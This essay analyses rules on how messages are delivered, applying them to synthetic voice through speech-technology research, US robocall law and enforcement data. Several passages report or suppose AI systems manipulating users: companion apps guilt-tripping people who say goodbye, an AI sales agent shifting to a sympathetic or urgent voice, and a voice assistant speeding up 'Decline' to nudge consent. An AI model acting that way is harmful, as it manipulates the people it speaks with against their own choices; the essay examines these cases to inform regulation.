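# Rules on How Messages Are Delivered and Their Lessons for Regulating Synthetic Voice

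## What it means to regulate delivery instead of content

Most law about speech concerns what a speaker says, such as a false claim about a product, a threat, or a libel. A smaller group of rules concerns how a message is delivered. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Several countries ban subliminal techniques in broadcasting, which use stimuli the audience does not consciously perceive, and some limit how loud advertisements can be.

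These rules have become interesting again because computers now speak well. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025), a survey last revised in November 2026, reports that synthetic speech can be natural enough to deceive listeners. It can also sound warm, worried or hurt. Online safety regimes, such as the UK's Online Safety Act, require online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal or harmful material. They mostly deal with the content of posts and images, and a "goodnight" spoken in a hurt voice contains no illegal or harmful material of that kind.

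### Form, content and conduct

Take one spoken sentence: "Don't hang up yet, your account closes tonight."

A content-focused rule applies to a message because of what it says or shows. If a message claims that an account closes tonight, whether it violates a rule against fraud depends almost entirely on whether the claim is true and what the sender wants from the recipient. It makes little difference whether a clerk, a recording or a letter delivers the message.

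A form-based rule regulates how a message is delivered, regardless of what it says. For example, a rule against uninvited calls in an artificial voice would prohibit software from calling someone to say "your library book is due tonight" but would let a clerk make the same call. The software's call would break the rule even if the message were true.

A conduct rule regulates what a speaker or product does to the listener. For example, a rule might forbid pressing people to stay on a call after they have said they want to go. A sentence urging the listener to stay would then be allowed at the start of the call but would break the rule after the listener says goodbye, whether or not it is true and whether a person or a machine says it.

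A bank's honest automated call can break only the form-based rule, a human swindler only the content-focused rule, and an honest clerk who won't let a customer go only the conduct rule. But these categories overlap. An enforcer usually has to understand the words to tell that someone is pressing a listener to stay. A form-based rule with an exception for emergencies depends on what the call is about. And a listener can identify a caller from a familiar voice as readily as from the words "it's Anna", so a copied voice is arguably both form and content.

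### What a speech system can vary

A written sentence leaves open most of how it will sound when spoken. In King's example, "I like apples," a speaker might stress any one of the three words. Older systems learned an average of the recordings they trained on, which flattened the intonation. Current systems are generative, meaning they learn the range of ways people say things and sample from it, so the same text comes out differently each time.

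An operator can steer that sample. Parler, a system that King helped to develop, takes a description in ordinary English, such as "slightly expressive and animated speech with a moderate speed and pitch". Other systems copy a particular person. Microsoft's VALL-E needs about three seconds of someone's speech and reproduces the emotion in the recording as well as the voice. King is sceptical of the larger claims for VALL-E, noting that it cannot reproduce a Scottish accent, and he thinks such short recordings capture the physical character of a voice better than the speaker's habits.

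Speech synthesisers can control the pace of a single word. *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes one that estimates how long each speech sound should last, counted in slices of about 12 milliseconds. For "bat", it might give two slices to the b, four to the vowel and one to the t. Multiplying the counts for every sound in a word stretches or shrinks that word without changing the pace of the rest of the sentence.

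Emotion can also be adjusted separately from the words. *CoCoEmo* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares the activity that emotional and neutral recordings of the same speaker produce inside a speech model, then averages the differences to get a direction, v, for that emotion. While the model generates new speech, the method replaces its internal state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and rescales the result to the original size of h. Directions for different emotions can be combined in a weighted sum, such as two parts happiness to one part sadness. With this method, a system can say "I'm fine" and sound frustrated.

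An operator can slow a synthetic voice without changing its speed setting. In *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?*, Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) had 22 commercial voices, 11 from Google and 11 from OpenAI, read a 105-word script ten times in a "polite and formal" manner and ten times in a "casual and informal" one. The instructions never mentioned speed. Every voice was slower when asked to be polite, and the difference was statistically significant for all of Google's voices and eight of OpenAI's. One Google voice averaged 48 seconds for the polite reading and 33 for the casual one. An investigator who checked the records of an operator using such a prompt would find an instruction to be polite but none about speed.

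Developers still have limited control over how a synthetic voice sounds. King argues that the main obstacle is theoretical, because there is no agreed scheme for labelling the full range of vocal expression and developers cannot reliably control what they cannot label. Wang and colleagues get further than his account would suggest, but their directions come from recordings that already carried emotion labels, so any errors in the labels carry over. Sampling adds a practical difficulty, since a company can aim for a sympathetic voice without any guarantee that a given call will have one. Developers therefore often generate several versions and filter out the bad ones.

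### Measuring a voice and reading its emotion

Prosody here means the pitch, pace, loudness, rhythm and pauses of speech, as distinct from its words. King would object to this definition because he treats prosody as a linguistic abstraction and the measurable quantities as only its acoustic correlates. The distinction matters to a regulator because the abstraction and its correlates are not equally easy to prove.

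The correlates can be measured directly from the recording. Fundamental frequency is the rate at which the sound wave repeats, which listeners hear as pitch. Amplitude corresponds roughly to loudness, and duration gives pace. Major and Chatterjee (2026), in *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, measured frequency, duration and loudness for a free set of emotional recordings that researchers often reuse. A public software toolkit calculates 62 standard parameters of this kind, and two laboratories that run it on the same file should get the same numbers.

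Measuring a voice's acoustic features is easier than inferring an emotion from them. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024) reviews nearly three decades of attempts, starting with a 1996 study by Rainer Banse and Klaus Scherer that related 29 acoustic features to 14 emotional states. Some of the resulting profiles are hard to tell apart. Sad and ashamed voices are both quiet, with sad voices also thin, while hot anger and desperation both sound high and bright, with desperation slower. The 14 states do not include hurt.

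Later work added features and data but didn't produce a stable mapping between sound and emotion. An analysis of more than 3,000 minutes of emotional speech found that the link between sound and intended emotion varied substantially with the speaker's country and language. People tend to sound lower when sad than when happy, but nobody can say how much lower a voice must be to count as sad. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues call the idea of an acoustic signature for every emotional state "illusory".

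One could ask listeners to judge tone instead, but they often disagree. In the data behind *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), five listeners judged each of 6,902 clips. A single judgement matched the emotion the speaker meant to express about 66% of the time, and the most popular answer among the five matched it 79% of the time. All five agreed on only 1,792 clips, roughly a quarter. Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) argues that much of it reflects real differences in how people hear, and that researchers should keep it in the data.

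The same figures also give some reason for hope, because whenever all five agreed on a clip, they were right about the intended emotion. A panel could therefore probably settle the blatant cases. It is unclear how many commercial voices would be blatant, since recordings made for research lean towards caricature, as Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues warn, and a company has reasons to be subtler. Unlike a cap on the difference in speed between two words, a rule against sounding hurt can't rest on a measurement.

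### Four test cases

Four invented cases show where the kinds of rule come apart.

An AI agent makes an unsolicited call to a woman and offers her home insurance. All of its factual statements are true, but its voice turns sympathetic when she mentions a recent flood and urgent when she hesitates.

In one test case, a man tells a companion app that he is going to bed, and the voice answers "All right, goodnight" but sounds hurt. The case adapts a practice already found in text chats. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in text chats with six popular companion apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of the farewells, the app replied with a manipulative tactic, such as a guilt appeal or a hook for the user's curiosity. One line of the kind they describe is "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave".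 A transcript would reveal the manipulation in that line, but not in the test case, where the words are harmless and all the pressure is in the voice.

A stranger clones a young woman's voice from a clip she posted online. Her father then gets a call in that voice saying she has lost her purse and needs money that night.

A voice assistant asks for permission to use someone's fitness data and ends with "Please choose Decline or Accept". It says "Decline" 20% faster than normal and "Accept" at the usual pace. The sentence and the 20% figure come from Leschanowsky and colleagues, who expected the slower word to stand out and be chosen more often.

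### Five questions for any rule

Whether a rule on delivery would help in these cases depends on whether anyone can observe a breach, whether the regulated form of delivery corresponds to the harm, how easily a speaker can evade the rule, who can enforce it, and what lawful speech it burdens.

The consent prompt is the easiest to check, since a recording and a timer are enough. Listening alone may not be enough, because when Leschanowsky and colleagues asked 20 people to rate the sentence, speeding up either word by 20% did not make it sound significantly less natural. Deciding whether the goodnight sounds hurt takes human judges, who will not always agree. It is easier to tell when a conduct rule about goodbyes begins to apply, because the goodbye appears in the text. De Freitas and colleagues searched chat logs for 60 common parting phrases and found at least one in 23% of conversations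 with the chatbot Cleverbot and in about 12% of those in two other collections.

The link between how a message is delivered and the harm it does is weakest in the sales call. The voice that pushes insurance could also read out a flood warning, and a human salesman can sound as urgent as he likes without falling under a rule about artificial voices. The link is much closer for the consent prompt, because the trick lies entirely in the uneven timing. Whether the trick works on people is still an empirical question. Shoppers' impressions, such as those of the listeners in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) who thought tone mattered more than wording, are only a start toward answering it.

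A closely fitted rule can be easy to evade, though. If a rule requires "accept" and "decline" to be spoken at equal speed, a designer can still raise the pitch of one word, make it louder or put a pause in front of it. A broader rule against giving either option more prominence would prevent this, but a timer could no longer prove a breach, and the dispute would again be about what listeners notice.

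The randomness of generative speech makes enforcement difficult. An inspector who rings the insurance line the next day will hear a different version, perhaps a calmer one. She would need the recording of the original call or a large enough sample of new ones, similar to the ten readings per voice that Rabin and colleagues collected. Enforcement also depends on listeners noticing the problem. The woman with the flooded house knows that she got an unwanted call and can complain about it, but the man with the companion app may just feel guilty and stay another half hour.

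Expressive synthetic voices have lawful uses. They read books aloud to blind people and dub films, and companion apps that use them can ease loneliness. A ban on emotion in synthetic voices would stop a companion app from sounding hurt when a user says goodnight, but it would also remove emotion from all of these uses. King notes that researchers developed voice cloning partly for people with motor neurone disease, who lose the ability to speak and can keep a synthetic copy of their own voice. A daughter with that illness might well have an honest reason to phone her father in her cloned voice and ask him for money.

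## What counts as an artificial or prerecorded voice

US law already has a rule for AI agents that make uninvited sales calls, but Congress never defined "artificial" or "prerecorded" in the TCPA's phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice". This hardly mattered when recorded sales pitches were easy to recognize. Since then, agencies and courts have had to decide whether the phrase covers a person who talks by playing recorded clips, software that composes its replies during the call, or a video that plays only if someone taps it.

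### The lines, the consent and the exemptions

The voice rule has one provision for a list of specially protected lines and another for homes. According to the statute's text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service, the list covers emergency lines such as 911 and poison control centres, the rooms of hospital patients and of residents in homes for the elderly, mobile phones, and any other service that charges the person called. The first provision makes it unlawful to make "any call" to one of these numbers with an artificial or prerecorded voice. The second makes it unlawful to "initiate" a call to a home with such a voice "to deliver a message". Callers abroad must obey both provisions when calling someone in the United States.

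Either kind of call is lawful if it is made for an emergency or if the called person gave prior express consent. The statute also lists an exception for collecting debts owed to the government, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2020 on free speech grounds.

Beyond that, the two provisions differ mainly in how much the FCC can exempt. It has broad power to exempt calls to homes. Under one regulation, described in the Ninth Circuit's *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), a tax-exempt nonprofit may leave up to three recorded messages on a residential line in any 30 days without asking first, if it honours requests to stop. For mobiles, the FCC can exempt only calls that are free to the called person, and it has attached conditions when it has done so, for instance for parcel notices. A charity's recorded appeal may therefore be lawful on a landline but unlawful on a mobile.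 The distinction between residential lines and mobiles is also becoming less clear. In *Howard*, neither side disputed that a man's mobile was also his residential line, so both provisions protected it.

In August 2026, the political group Club for Growth petitioned the FCC to loosen the mobile provision so that political callers could ring mobiles without consent, using a recorded or AI-generated voice. The group does not dispute that the statute covers AI voices, which is why it is asking for an exemption. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) notes that the group offers call limits and opt-outs in return, and that FCC commissioner Anna Gomez opposes the request. The National Consumer Law Center also opposes it. Writing for the center, Rouzer (2026) warned in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* of deepfakes that mimic recognisable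 voices. The petition was still pending in late October, when Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) reported that an FCC spokesperson had told Reuters there were "zero plans" to act on it.

The consent a caller needs depends on the kind of call and, since this year, on where the case is heard. The FCC's regulations in the eCFR (the online edition of federal rules) require written consent for calls that advertise or sell something. Nonprofits and certain health care callers need only ordinary consent, which can be spoken. *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* (Maatman, Riley and Garippo, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that the FCC had no power to require written consent. The statute requires "prior express consent" and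 does not distinguish sales calls from other calls, so spoken consent is enough in those three states.

### Why Congress picked out recorded voices

Congress said in its findings for the 1991 act that people who received automated or prerecorded calls at home considered them a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". Businesses had complained too. These findings give a clear rationale for a form-based rule, since on this view a true message from a respectable caller was as much of a nuisance as a fraudulent one.

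The findings are less helpful on why recordings annoyed people. One possibility is that nobody can interrupt a recording or ask it a question. Another is volume, since a caller who doesn't have to pay someone to talk can ring thousands of homes in an evening. A federal court in Illinois had volume in mind in 2025 when it described robocalls as calls placed "en masse" without a live operator, in a passage quoted in JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call*.

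In 1991 it did not matter whether the statute was about the frustration of talking to a tape or the volume of calls, because the same machines caused both. It matters a great deal for software that can hold a conversation, which removes that frustration but makes mass calling cheaper than ever. There is a case for leaving conversational agents out of the statute if it is about the frustration, but not if it is about volume. Neither explanation concerns how persuasive a voice is.

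The FTC's parallel rule, the Telemarketing Sales Rule of 1995, was amended in 2008 to bar most sales calls that deliver "a prerecorded message" unless the person called has agreed in writing. The agreement must show that the person is willing to receive such calls and include their phone number and signature. Charities may play recordings to their members and past donors without such an agreement. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2019), the FTC reasoned that a ringing phone is already disruptive, and that the intrusion is far worse "when there is no human being on the other end of the line".

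### Soundboard

Soundboard software tested that reasoning because a human agent was on the line but the listener heard a recording. The agent listens to the called person and answers by pressing keys that play clips. Some clips deliver the sales pitch, and others are short conversational replies, such as "I understand" or "yeah". One may assure the called person that a real person is choosing the clips. If no clip fits, the agent can speak directly.

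In 2009 the telemarketing company Call Assistant asked FTC staff whether the new rule on recorded messages applied to a system in which sound files stood in for the agent's voice. The company said each agent would handle one call at a time and could speak whenever necessary. The staff replied that the rule did not apply. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017) quotes their reason, that an ordinary robocall has no live agent "who controls the content and continuity of what is said". The staff limited their answer to companies that worked as Call Assistant had described.

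People complained that they got answers that didn't match their questions, or that they asked for a live person and never got one. The FTC staff also learned that agents were handling several calls at once. After meeting with the industry, the staff withdrew the 2009 letter in November 2016 and gave telemarketers six months to comply.

The staff gave two grounds for the reversal, and they support different rules. The evidence that agents handled several calls at once suggests a rule about staffing that would let an agent keep using clips if she gave one caller her full attention. But the staff also pointed to the wording. A soundboard call does "deliver a prerecorded message" however attentive the agent is, so on that ground the 2009 letter had been wrong from the start. The staff applied the wording to everyone, so even attentive agents lost the exemption.

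The blunt version of the rule has some merit because it is easier to establish whether a voice was a recording than how many calls an agent was running. A called person can't see the number of calls, and neither can an investigator without the company's records. But the blunt version also covers some calls that have little in common with the ones people complained about.

The courts never decided whether a clip chosen by a live person is a prerecorded message. The Soundboard Association, a trade group, sued in January 2017, arguing that the FTC should have invited public comment before its staff issued the 2016 letter and that the rule, with its exception for past donors, violated free speech. It did not argue that the staff had misread the rule. The district court rejected both arguments that April. A year later the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case by two votes to one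 without reaching either argument, because a staff letter was not a final decision of the Commission and so could not be challenged. Judge Patricia Millett, dissenting, thought the staff had written on the Commission's behalf and noted that companies could not appeal the letter. In April 2019, *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'* (Mauro and Coyle, 2019) reported that the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case. The letter stood, and the FTC (2018) had already told marketers to keep treating soundboard calls as robocalls.

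The FCC faced the same question under the TCPA. NorthStar Alarm Services, a home security company, asked it to rule that soundboard calls do not use a prerecorded voice to deliver a message, arguing that a live agent plays many short clips and not one continuous recording. The FCC refused in 2020, holding that a call initiated with a recorded voice falls under the statute even if a live agent selects the recordings. This position was sturdier than the FTC staff's because it did not depend on how agents behaved. It also settled much of what the FCC would later say about AI, since software that picks every sentence can't exempt a call if a person doing so can't.

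### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in a clone of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI calls two months earlier. On 8 February it released a ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which took effect the same day.

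The central argument is that AI-generated voices are "artificial" because "a person is not speaking them", whether the software invents a voice or copies a real person's from an audio clip. If an AI system plays recorded clips instead, the call uses a "prerecorded" voice. Anyone who makes either kind of call needs prior express consent, must state at the start who is responsible for it, and must offer a way to opt out if the call is selling something.

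The FCC cited *Trim v. Reward Zone*, a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision that described an artificial voice as including a human-sounding voice "originated by artificial intelligence". This is weak support, because the case was about whether text messages could be a "voice", and the remark about AI did not decide any issue between the parties. The court held that text messages are not a voice, relying on a dictionary that defined voice as sound from the human larynx. That definition helps the FCC indirectly, because a synthetic voice does not come from a larynx, so "artificial" must extend the statute to sounds that only resemble a human voice, or the word would have no effect.

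The FCC also refused to exempt systems claimed to be as good as a live agent. A group of 26 state attorneys general had urged it to treat any AI technology that generates a human voice as artificial. The FCC thought an exemption would invite unscrupulous companies to exploit the ambiguity, and its soundboard ruling already weighed against one. No commenter opposed these conclusions, so the FCC never had to answer the best opposing argument, which is that an agent able to listen, answer and accept a refusal avoids much of what people disliked about recorded messages. The FCC conceded that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy, but said people can decide for themselves by giving or withholding consent.

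That answer is reasonable for a company with something to sell, but it works less well for fraud. The FCC suggested that the consent requirement would also teach people to be cautious about calls they had not agreed to. However, a father who hears his daughter's voice asking for money does not think he is receiving an artificial-voice call. The requirement does let the authorities bring a charge afterwards without having to prove that the caller lied.

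The test "a person is not speaking them" is usable because it depends only on where the sound comes from, but it gives awkward results in some cases. A woman with motor neurone disease who types a message for her synthetic voice to read over the phone isn't speaking in the ordinary sense, so her father would need to have expressly agreed to such calls. A swindler who talks into software that converts his voice into hers is speaking live, so the test doesn't cover his call to her father. The FCC also called cloned voices artificial because the technology simulates a human voice, and that reason does cover the swindler's call. The FCC didn't specify in its ruling which reason governs when the two conflict.

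### What McLaughlin changed

Until June 2025, a trial judge hearing a case about an AI call would normally have treated the FCC's ruling as binding. The Supreme Court changed that in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, a clinic's lawsuit over unsolicited faxes. The lower courts had deferred to an FCC order on which faxes the TCPA covers. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that district courts in such cases must interpret the statute themselves, giving the agency's view only "appropriate respect."

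Courts have since used that freedom. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that text messages are not "telephone calls" under the part of the TCPA that lets people sue over violations of the do-not-call rules. Foley & Lardner's *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision* (2026) describes it as the first appellate ruling on the point since *McLaughlin*. *Steidinger* did not change the voice rule, as Holland & Knight (2026) note, but both it and *Bradford* show that courts can reject a settled FCC interpretation.

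Reading "artificial" to include synthetic voices looks safer than most interpretations. In ordinary English, a voice synthesised by a computer is artificial, and because the statute says "artificial or prerecorded", a voice need only be one of the two. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN*, a commentary from a site that follows this litigation, reaches the same conclusion by a weaker argument. It concedes that a system which generates its replies in real time may not be "prerecorded", but argues that nobody can plausibly deny that artificial intelligence is artificial. In the statute, however, "artificial" describes the voice, not the intelligence behind it.

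A defendant could still argue that a conversational agent does not use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress paired the two adjectives, the argument would go, because it had canned messages in mind, and the residential provision covers using the voice "to deliver a message", which suggests one-way communication. But the mobile provision lacks that phrase, and most people now answer calls on mobiles. The argument is more promising under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which refers to a prerecorded message and does not use the word "artificial", because a conversational agent generates its sentences during the call.

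No federal appeals court appears to have ruled on a conversational AI agent yet. A proposed class action in Texas could produce a ruling. It accuses three affiliated law firms of using AI-generated calls to find clients, according to Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*. In another case, a court dismissed the TCPA claims of a man who had received text messages from an AI assistant, according to the case-law site Midpage's summary of *Trupia v. Bob Moore Enterprises*. Because the messages were not spoken, the case offers little guidance on voice agents.

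Plaintiffs have the more practical problem of showing that the voice was artificial. Manatt's *Timing, Content and ‘Unnatural’ Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive* reports that a claim in *Blair v. Assurance IQ* survived a motion to dismiss partly because the plaintiff said the voice sounded "unnaturally perfect". At that stage, a court assumes the facts alleged are true. The better speech systems imitate human hesitation, breathing and changes of pace, the less a called person can point to in a complaint.

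### Howard and the start of the call

*Howard* raised a different question about how a call must use the voice to fall under the rule. In October 2020 the Republican National Committee sent Jacob Howard of Arizona a text message urging him to vote. The message included a video of Ivanka Trump that downloaded automatically but played only if he tapped it. He sued under both provisions of the voice rule.

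The Ninth Circuit agreed with Howard that a text message is a "call", a conclusion it reached without relying on the FCC, and that the video contained an artificial or prerecorded voice. But the statute forbids *making* or *initiating* a call *using* such a voice, and the majority took those verbs to refer to "the manner in which a call is made or initiated". The message Howard received arrived silently, and the recording would have played only if Howard chose to listen, so the call did not begin with a recording.

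The majority defended this with examples. If a recorded voice at any point in a call broke the law, it would be illegal for a live caller to ask whether someone would mind taking an automated survey and then switch one on. It would also be illegal for a company representative to call a customer and put her on hold while a recorded notice played, or to play hold music with singing. A recorded voicemail still counts, because the recipient hears a recording from the start.

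Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the majority had in effect replaced "make any call using" with "begin any call using", words that Congress did not write. She considered the text and the video that came with it a single call that used a recorded voice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that had filed a brief in the case, made much the same complaint in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026).

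I think the majority's examples are stronger, if only because a ban on hold music with lyrics is so hard to believe.

It is less persuasive on the verbs, since people do say that someone "made a call using" a device that was first used halfway through. *Howard* binds only courts in the western states, but the Illinois court mentioned earlier had already reached a similar result in a suit over calls that began live and later included a recording.

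### The sales call and the companion

The insurance call clearly breaks the rule. The AI agent calls the woman at home or on her mobile without her consent, and a synthetic voice speaks from the first word, so *Howard* doesn't prevent the rule from applying. Mentioning the flood doesn't make this an emergency call, because the call's purpose is to sell her a policy.

Whether the call breaks the rule does not depend on the agent's sympathetic tone or urgency, so a flat synthetic voice reading the same offer would break it too. If she had once signed a form on a price comparison site agreeing to automated calls from this insurer, the agent would not breach the voice rule, however sympathetic or urgent it sounded. The rule lets her control whether the agent may call her, but not how it behaves during the call.

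A company might also avoid the rule by changing how the call starts. If a customer rings her insurer and an AI agent answers, the insurer has not called her, and the FCC's ruling deals with outbound calls. If the insurer rings her and a person says hello before handing her over to the software, *Howard* may protect the insurer. The on-hold example comes close, since the customer there never asked to hear a recording. A judge might well object to a three-second greeting whose only purpose is to avoid the statute, and on Judge Rawlinson's reading the call would be unlawful. But the majority's test depends on how the call began. One employee could open hundreds of such calls a day, which brings back the volume problem that ended the soundboard exemption.

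The voice rule does not cover the companion app's hurt goodnight, because the rule applies to calls to telephone lines, and the man opened the app himself without anyone dialling a number. The exclusion holds even though the voice is as artificial as the insurance agent's and the pressure on him is more personal.

The rule is more likely to apply when the app contacts him outside the conversation. If it called his mobile the next morning to say it had missed him, the call would use an artificial voice and need his consent. He may have given that consent in the sign-up screens, before he knew how the voice would respond when he said goodbye. If the app texted him a voice note instead, he would have to tap it to hear it, as Howard would have had to tap the video, so the voice rule would not apply, at least in the western states.

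## How well the telephone voice rules have been enforced

The AI insurance call in the first test case breaks the voice rule, and a recording of it would provide most of the proof. Punishing the caller is harder. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a briefing for Congress. Many of those calls were lawful, such as school closure notices and pharmacy reminders, so the total is a poor measure of lawbreaking. Still, the total is high given that Congress restricted these calls almost 35 years ago.

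### Calls and complaints

The usual source for call volumes is YouMail, a company with a call-blocking app. *Robocalls spike to pre-pandemic levels* (Morris, 2021) used YouMail's data to report that Americans received 4.6 billion robocalls, about 159 million a day, in February 2021, a few months before the FCC began requiring large carriers to authenticate calls. In June 2026 they received 4.25 billion, about 142 million a day. According to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, the annual total stayed between roughly 50 and 55 billion for five years. It came to 52.5 billion in 2025.

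The latest figures are a little better. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives 48.7 billion robocalls for the previous 12 months, the lowest 12-month total since November 2022. But *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, by Murray, Tracy and Mela (2025) for the consumer group US PIRG, found spam robocalls at a six-year high. If both counts are right, spam made up a larger share of a fairly steady total.

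Complaints have fallen further than calls. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) counts 46,189 complaints in 2021 and 33,137 in 2024 under the part of the TCPA that contains the voice rule. Those figures include complaints about junk faxes and autodialled calls. The FTC received more than 2.6 million complaints under the Do Not Call rules in fiscal year 2025, mostly about robocalls. That was more than the year before but about half the 2021 level, according to Orrick's *FTC releases its 2025 National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025).

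According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FTC credits law enforcement for the decline in robocall complaints since their 2017 peak, including its suits against internet telephone providers and suppliers of dialling and soundboard software. Those suits may have helped, but calls did not fall in step with complaints after 2021, which suggests that some people stopped reporting calls or that their phones began to label or silence them. Some callers also seem to have switched to text. The Congressional Research Service reports that automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023.

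### Fines without payment

The FCC can fine a robocaller but can't go to court to collect the money. It has to refer an unpaid fine to the Department of Justice, which often cannot find the caller or has more urgent cases. In 2024 the FCC proposed one fine for robocalls and spoofing (displaying a false caller ID) and made it final the same year. Neither the FCC nor the Department of Justice collected anything that year for violations of the TCPA or the caller ID law. They collected none of the penalties imposed in 2023 either.

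The FCC has told Congress about ten cases of unpaid fines that it referred to the Department of Justice between 2018 and 2024. The fines total about $900 million. The largest, nearly $300 million, was against a group that made billions of calls about car warranties. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department had actively pursued two of the nine cases referred by November 2023.

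Penalties reported as successes do not always bring in money. The Congressional Research Service says the department "recovered" $9.9 million in 2024 from an Idaho man who made thousands of spoofed calls. The FCC reported that nobody collected any money that year, so the department evidently won a court judgment, not a payment. In another case, a phone company accused of facilitating billions of illegal robocalls accepted a $10 million penalty, but the government suspended payment because the company could not afford it. The official figures also arrive late. Commsrisk, a site that covers telecoms fraud, has criticised the FCC for changing the period covered by its annual report, and the December 2025 edition stops at the end of 2024.

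The FTC has done better. Orrick reports that it has collected nearly $400 million from violators since the Do Not Call registry opened in 2003. That sum covers live sales calls too, and much of it came from established companies. The satellite broadcaster Dish Network alone agreed in 2020 to pay the federal government $126 million.

Most of the ten unpaid FCC fines are based wholly or partly on false caller ID. One reason is that until the end of 2019, the FCC had to send most callers a formal warning before it could propose a fine under the voice rule, and it had a year to act. This made it hard to fine a swindler under that rule if he changed company names every few months. The TRACED Act, passed that December, removed the warning requirement and gave the FCC four years to pursue intentional violations.

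### Why reachable callers comply

Private lawsuits provide much of the enforcement that the FCC can't. Under the TCPA, a person who receives an illegal robocall can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the rule knowingly. She doesn't have to show that the call contained a lie or cost her anything. A company that makes a thousand such calls risks between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and lawyers can combine the claims of everyone it called into a class action.

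Because damages are counted per call, they can add up to enormous sums. In 2019 an Oregon jury found that ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products, had made about 1.85 million illegal robocalls. At $500 each, the damages came to $925 million. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld the finding against ViSalus but told the trial judge to reconsider whether such a large award was constitutional.

Most companies with an office and a bank account would not knowingly take that risk, and they spend money to avoid it. The FCC runs a database of phone numbers that have changed hands, because a company may have consent from a number's old owner and call the new one by mistake. A company that checks the database first is protected from liability if the database is wrong. The need for such checks also illustrates the burden on honest callers, who can owe damages for an out-of-date customer list.

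A call can comply with the rules and still be unwanted. One form on a price comparison site can record a person's consent to calls from a long list of sellers. The FCC adopted a rule requiring separate consent for each seller, but a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025, days before it was to take effect. The woman with the flooded house may have agreed to the insurer's call without having heard of the insurer.

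The rules do little to deter fraudsters abroad, who have the most to gain from a convincing synthetic voice. About 90% of all robocalls, legal and illegal, appear to come from within the United States, but the Congressional Research Service cites research suggesting that a large share of the illegal ones, possibly most, originate overseas. Callers who are already committing fraud gain nothing by asking for consent, and people cannot collect on a $1,500 claim against a caller they cannot identify.

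### What carriers added

Since 2021 the FCC has relied more on phone companies to enforce the rules. Its main tool is STIR/SHAKEN, a system that checks whether a call really comes from the number displayed. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call and grades it. The top grade means the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. The middle grade means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right, and the lowest is for calls it can't vouch for, such as those from foreign networks. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and uses the grade to decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

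The system works only where both networks support it, and many older networks don't. Large carriers have almost finished installing it, but only about 45% of all call traffic carries the top grade. US PIRG found that 44% of phone companies had fully installed the required software by September 2025, down from 47% a year earlier, according to CBS News. The Congressional Research Service credits the system with a decline of about 11% in spoofed, illegal and high-volume calls between 2021 and 2022, but says its effect on total volume is hard to isolate.

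A signature can't show whether the caller is lying or whether a synthetic voice will speak once someone answers. TNS, which sells call-protection services to carriers and so has an interest in raising the concern, warns that fraudsters can exploit even highly authenticated calls.

Carriers can also trace calls. An industry group asks the company that delivered a call which company it got the call from, then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the company that first accepted the call or can trace it no further. Each company must answer within 24 hours. A company that refuses can be removed from an FCC register of phone companies, after which other carriers must reject its calls. In August 2025 the FCC removed nearly 1,400 companies from the register.

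Robocalls fell to just under 3.8 billion in October 2025, about 24% below their April peak, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025). The removals can't explain the whole decline, which began months before them. By June 2026, more than a third of the decline had reversed. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a common pattern, in which volume drops after a crackdown and then recovers as callers find new numbers and routes.

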